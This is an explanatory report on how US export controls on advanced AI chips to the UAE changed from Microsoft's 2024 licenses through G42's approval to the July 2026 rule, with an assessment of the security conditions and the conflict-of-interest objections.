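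A large theft of the chips would probably be discovered, though the controls on them would not physically prevent one. Microsoft operates the facility, the license names the parties that may receive the goods, and an inspector can compare the machines in the racks with the shipping records. BIS can also do its own checks after delivery. The UAE's record gives reason for concern. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators wrote that the country had long been a "leading transshipment hub" for controlled technology. But counting servers in one American company's building is much easier than following goods through a chain of traders.

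A more serious problem is that a Chinese developer could set up a company in a third country and rent computing power through it. The training ban would make this illegal, but it would work only if Microsoft found out who was behind the account. G42's documents describe strict customer checks, with special attention to anyone training the most advanced models, but CSIS lists these checks separately from the license requirements. The assurance agreement, a private contract, also requires such checks. Whether the license itself requires them is unknown.

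CSIS argued that providers need to monitor patterns of use as well as check a customer's identity at the start, and doubted that existing security frameworks were adequate for this. Encryption could make the monitoring harder. G42's cloud company, Core42, encrypts customers' data on Microsoft's system so that foreign governments cannot read it even if they obtain it. Microsoft could presumably still see how many chips a customer used and for how long, but the encryption may limit what it can learn about the work itself.

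The terms are also unclear about whether customers from D:5 countries may run models without training them. The access restrictions may rule this out if they apply to remote users, but if they apply only to people entering the building, the reported terms would not prohibit it. Axios's sources did not explain what counts as training, so it is also unclear whether these customers could adjust an existing model with new data or use one to generate training material for a different model elsewhere.

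None of the reported conditions specifically mentions model weights. Computer security monitoring and limits on access would help protect them, and Microsoft's "strong cybersecurity" conditions may go further. By November 2025 the company was using its Emirati chips to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A chip needs a model's weights in memory to run it, so at least some of those weights were probably in the country. This makes CSIS's doubts about state attackers more pressing.

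The reported rules mostly screen insiders by who they are. They would keep out an engineer employed by a Chinese company or a person under US sanctions, but would not necessarily catch an approved employee of any nationality who took a bribe or gave in to threats. Monitoring might reveal unusual behavior, and G42's standard policies include personnel security, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether the license requires background checks or two people present for sensitive work.

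### The response in Congress

No congressional committee appears to have responded publicly to the approval in December 2024. It is not publicly known whether McCaul and Moolenaar got the briefing they requested in July, or whether McCaul read the license file.

The closest thing to a response came on 2 January 2025, when Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, wrote to Raimondo about a planned worldwide system of controls on AI chips and model weights. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats published the letter in *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines Against Doing Business* (2025). They wrote that they still had "serious concerns" about the Microsoft–G42 deal and the UAE's ties to China, but they also saw foreign demand for American AI as a chance to "pry both companies and countries out of Beijing's orbit". They did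 not mention the license or ask Raimondo to revoke it. Axios connected their letter to the recent approval in *Lawmakers push for AI chip restrictions to counter China* (2025).

The lawmakers wanted the new rules to bar exports of advanced American chips to any country that housed a Chinese military base or regularly hosted Chinese forces or intelligence capabilities. Countries that hosted Huawei cloud infrastructure would face limits on access to the weights of closed American models. The lawmakers did not say whether they thought the UAE would fail either test. The Huawei test might have been a problem for the UAE, since CSIS noted that the state-owned telecom company e& had launched a cloud platform with Huawei in 2022. The lawmakers also wanted the most sophisticated models to continue to be trained in the United States, which was compatible with Microsoft's plan to use its chips in the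 UAE mainly for inference.

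## From single licenses to license-free shipments, 2025 to 2026

BIS was already looking for an alternative to single licenses when it approved Microsoft's. At the end of September 2024, it opened its "validated end-user" program to data centers. The program had long let approved foreign companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each order. A data center operator could now apply once, disclosing its customers, its security arrangements and any links to D:5 countries, and BIS would seek assurances from the host government. Once a site was approved, its operator could order chips as needed, subject to inspections and regular reports. BIS does not appear to have announced any approved site in the UAE.

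### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide system that Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had written about, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, then exempted some buyers based on their location. The Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy without limit, countries of concern could buy nothing, and the rest, including the UAE, could buy up to a cap.

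Each middle-tier country's cap for 2025 through 2027 was roughly the computing power of 50,000 H100s, or 158,000 A100 equivalents. Microsoft's Biden-era chips in the UAE, at 21,500 A100 equivalents, would have used about 14 percent of the UAE's cap. But large American cloud companies could avoid the national caps with a company-wide authorization. They had to meet security standards, keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. G42 could apply only for a more limited authorization, so the rule favored American companies as holders of chips in the Gulf.

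Brad Smith said at first that Microsoft could comply. By late February he was asking the Trump administration to drop the numerical limits and keep the security standards. He argued that customers in middle-tier countries, including Switzerland, Israel and the UAE, would doubt they could rely on American suppliers and would turn to Chinese ones. Microsoft had an interest in the outcome because it was selling to those customers, but Smith objected to the limits, not to conditions like those on its own licenses.

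On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. According to the law firm Covington, BIS never formally repealed it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the administration no longer planned to replace it. With the rule unenforced, exports to the UAE again fell under the October 2023 rule, which set no national cap but required a license for every shipment.

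### The May 2025 framework

The Emiratis had been lobbying for more chips since the start of Trump's term. Sheikh Tahnoon dined with the president on 18 March, and three days later the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over a decade. Georgia Adamson of CSIS urged caution on any chip transfers because of the UAE's extensive ties to Beijing.

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May, the two governments announced a framework for cooperation on AI. It included a 1-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. Press reports described a preliminary agreement that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. Even if all of them were H100s, that would be ten times as many chips in one year as the Diffusion Rule's national cap would have allowed in three. The security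 conditions were unclear at the time, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025).

The framework did not itself license any shipments. G42's share was the hardest part to settle. Microsoft managed the chips under the 2024 arrangement, but G42 then pressed US officials to let it operate chips directly, according to The New York Times' *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. In July 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce did not plan to approve any chips for G42, according to Middle East Eye.

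### Microsoft's new licenses, then G42's

American companies received licenses first. In September 2025 Commerce licensed Microsoft to ship a further 60,400 A100 equivalents to the UAE, including GB300 chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Some news reports mistook this for about 60,000 chips. Nvidia advertises the GB300 at roughly 2,500 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, about eight times the A100's speed. If Microsoft used that measure and bought only GB300s, it would have needed about 7,500 of them. The new licenses still nearly quadrupled Microsoft's licensed computing power in the country, to 81,900 A100 equivalents.

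In October the government approved exports for other American companies operating in the UAE, such as Oracle, but not for G42. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company had the security to house and own the most advanced chips itself, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*.

Commerce changed course on 19 November, authorizing the export of up to 35,000 GB300s to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi AI company. By the same rough measure, G42's share was equivalent to 280,000 A100s, more than three times the total Microsoft had received licenses for. G42 announced that the approval would allow "full-scale deployment", but Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimated that the chips would fill only a 100-megawatt data center, a fiftieth of the planned campus. By July 2026, G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown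 size.

The November approval differed from Microsoft's in size and in who controls the chips. At a Microsoft site, an American company runs the machines, decides which customers to accept and can cut one off. It is subject to US courts and stands to lose far more than its Emirati business if it breaks the rules. When G42 owns the chips, G42 makes those decisions. The exporter is not responsible for conditions directed at G42 and has little control over the chips after delivery. BIS could punish G42 by refusing later shipments or putting it on the Entity List, but neither step would take away the chips it already has.

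Commerce tried to make up for this with what it called "rigorous security and reporting requirements". In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let US officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of export rules. He called it "unprecedented", according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Continuous monitoring could reveal more than occasional inspections, though officials would rely on a system built by the company they were checking. The Senate Banking Democrats made a similar objection to a security framework G42 announced that month, arguing that it let the company help define the standards for its own purchases.

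### The July 2026 rule

BIS largely ended case-by-case approval for the main buyers with a rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE out of group D:4 and out of D:3, which reflects concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and into A:5, the favored group that includes many NATO members. Freifeld (2026) notes in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only A:5 country that does not belong to the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments coordinate their controls on sensitive goods.

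Under the October 2023 rule, joining A:5 would have ended the license requirement for chips sent to the UAE. BIS kept the requirement anyway, and for the most powerful chips it did so by relying on the worldwide license requirement in the Diffusion Rule, which it had stopped enforcing in most places. It then exempted shipments if the final recipient and all end users were on an approved list:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
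- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Their approval has no expiry date.
- **G42 and its cloud company, Core42**, whose approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise.

BIS wrote in the rule's introduction that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by that date. Morgan Lewis pointed out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean majority American ownership or only U.S. registration, which would do much less to change who controls the chips.

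Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which could contest Microsoft's application in 2024, has no stated role. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there was no longer room for debate within the administration about companies already on the list.

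The rule left some controls in place. Chips for anyone else in the UAE still need a license, including those for MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon. BIS said it would "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Approved companies must still obey the Entity List and the restrictions on weapons and military-intelligence uses, and the headquarters test from the October 2023 rule still applies. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

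Just Security wrote that the change gave the Emirati government and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology, while Morgan Lewis stressed that it "does not generally ease" chip exports to the country. Both descriptions are defensible because the list is short but includes the companies most likely to buy chips in large numbers, and the rule does not limit how many they may buy.

| Step | Who could hold the chips in the UAE | How many | Main conditions |
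|---|---|---|---|
| Biden-era licenses | Microsoft | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Reported limits on access and on training models |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Mainly American companies with company-wide approval | Up to 7 percent of a company's AI computing power; about 50,000 H100s for buyers under the national cap | Security standards |
| September 2025 licenses | Microsoft | 60,400 A100 equivalents | Unpublished |
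| November 2025 approval | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 rule | Eight American companies, UAE government agencies, and G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | No limit | General export rules |

### Whether the 2024 conditions still apply

The conditions on Microsoft's 2024 license probably no longer bind the chips it has already shipped. Under BIS's *Issuance of licenses*, such conditions end once the goods no longer need a license, and since July 2026 Microsoft has been able to send such chips to its own sites in the UAE without one. The guidance on the validated end-user program in BIS's *SNAP-R FAQs* applied the same provision to the continued use of goods as well as to new shipments. Just Security also concluded that the old limits on remote access from China had lapsed, because the government had imposed them through licenses that no longer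 apply.

Neither BIS nor Microsoft has publicly confirmed this, and the answer could depend on who is named in the license. Every end user must be on the approved list. Khazna, which built Microsoft's data centers, is not on it, and G42's entry does not cover subsidiaries in general, whereas the entries for American companies do. If Khazna is a recipient or end user of the chips under the license, some of the license's conditions might still apply. Cloud customers are less likely to cause this problem, because if BIS counted everyone who rented computing power as an end user, Microsoft could serve almost nobody under the exemption.

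The general rules that remain are narrower than the reported ban on training models for anyone from a D:5 country. Under a policy that BIS announced in May 2025, a license may be required for training on behalf of a company based in China or another D:5 country, but only if the supplier knows or has reason to know that the model will serve weapons programs or military intelligence. A Chinese retailer training a model to recommend products would probably fall under the reported ban but outside the general rule. Microsoft can still turn such a customer away as a matter of company policy, and its private agreement with G42 bars Chinese firms from training models with its technology.

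G42's duty to report to the US government may also have ended in July if it came only from the November 2025 license. Helberg said G42 had agreed to the monitoring system, so that system may come from a separate commitment. The July rule does not mention the system.

### Reasons and objections

BIS justified the rule mainly by the UAE's value as a military partner. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the US-Israeli campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. It also cited trade, Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion, and the UAE's own export controls. Of these reasons, only the export controls bear directly on whether chips might reach China. BIS gave no evidence on how well G42 had kept its promises.

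Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, called the rule corrupt. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for about half a billion dollars. The family's businesses reportedly received at least $187 million up front. MGX later used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the Senate Banking Democrats, G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board.

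Warren called for Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. Commerce did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment. In its public statement, it repeated the military reasons and did not address the family's business. CNBC noted in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that nothing in the rule showed the financial dealings had influenced it. At the February hearing, Helberg had rejected a similar accusation about the earlier chip approvals, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway.

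The payments created a serious conflict of interest, but the order of events does not prove that they bought the policy. The Biden administration had licensed chips for Microsoft's site before the World Liberty deal, and the UAE's help in the war gave Trump another reason to reward it. But the Biden-era licenses left the chips with Microsoft. G42 was approved to own them only after the deal, and Commerce had reportedly resisted that approval.

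Talal Al Kaissi, Core42's chief executive, responded to security critics by disputing "inaccurate" commentary and arguing that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

A week after the November approval, Middle East Eye reported a US intelligence assessment that a base in the UAE had hosted Chinese military personnel. The assessment concerned the UAE, not G42, but Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had wanted to bar chip exports to countries that hosted Chinese forces.

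In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal gave more detail about the CIA officer who had assessed G42. According to a summary by Nasha Niva, when intelligence contradicted promises by G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, the officer told G42 or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. G42 may have corrected them, but such a warning could also have shown it what American agencies could see. The same account valued the Huawei equipment G42 removed at $150 million, far below the figure of $1.7 billion or more that G42 had given CSIS for all its scrapped Chinese equipment.

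### The war and G42's ownership

The war that helped the UAE win better treatment also made it a riskier place for chips. Early in the fighting, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March, according to an analysis Just Security published in July. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened Stargate, the large data center under construction on the Abu Dhabi campus. The security conditions on Microsoft's license were meant to prevent theft and misuse and did not protect the chips from missile strikes.

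Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center also took less time in the UAE, an average of 22 months against two years in the United States, according to Just Security. It estimated that returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if projects there were delayed by six months, construction costs other than computing equipment rose 10 percent, and war insurance cost 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Satellite images suggested that work on Stargate was continuing.

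For G42, the more pressing date is 6 April 2027. On 4 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies and were also considering setting up a new company in the United States. They had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment. TNW argued that American ownership was the only arrangement that would not need renewing. Under the rule, BIS can extend the approval or G42 can apply for a new one, but neither would give the company much certainty while it builds a campus that will take years to finish.

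Even a sale might not settle who controls the chips. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own stakes in G42, while Sheikh Tahnoon remains its chairman. An American majority would give US authorities more power over the company if the new owners could choose its management and customers. By early December 2026, no sale or extension appeared to have been publicly announced. If neither happens by April, G42 will again need a license for new chips, while Microsoft will not.
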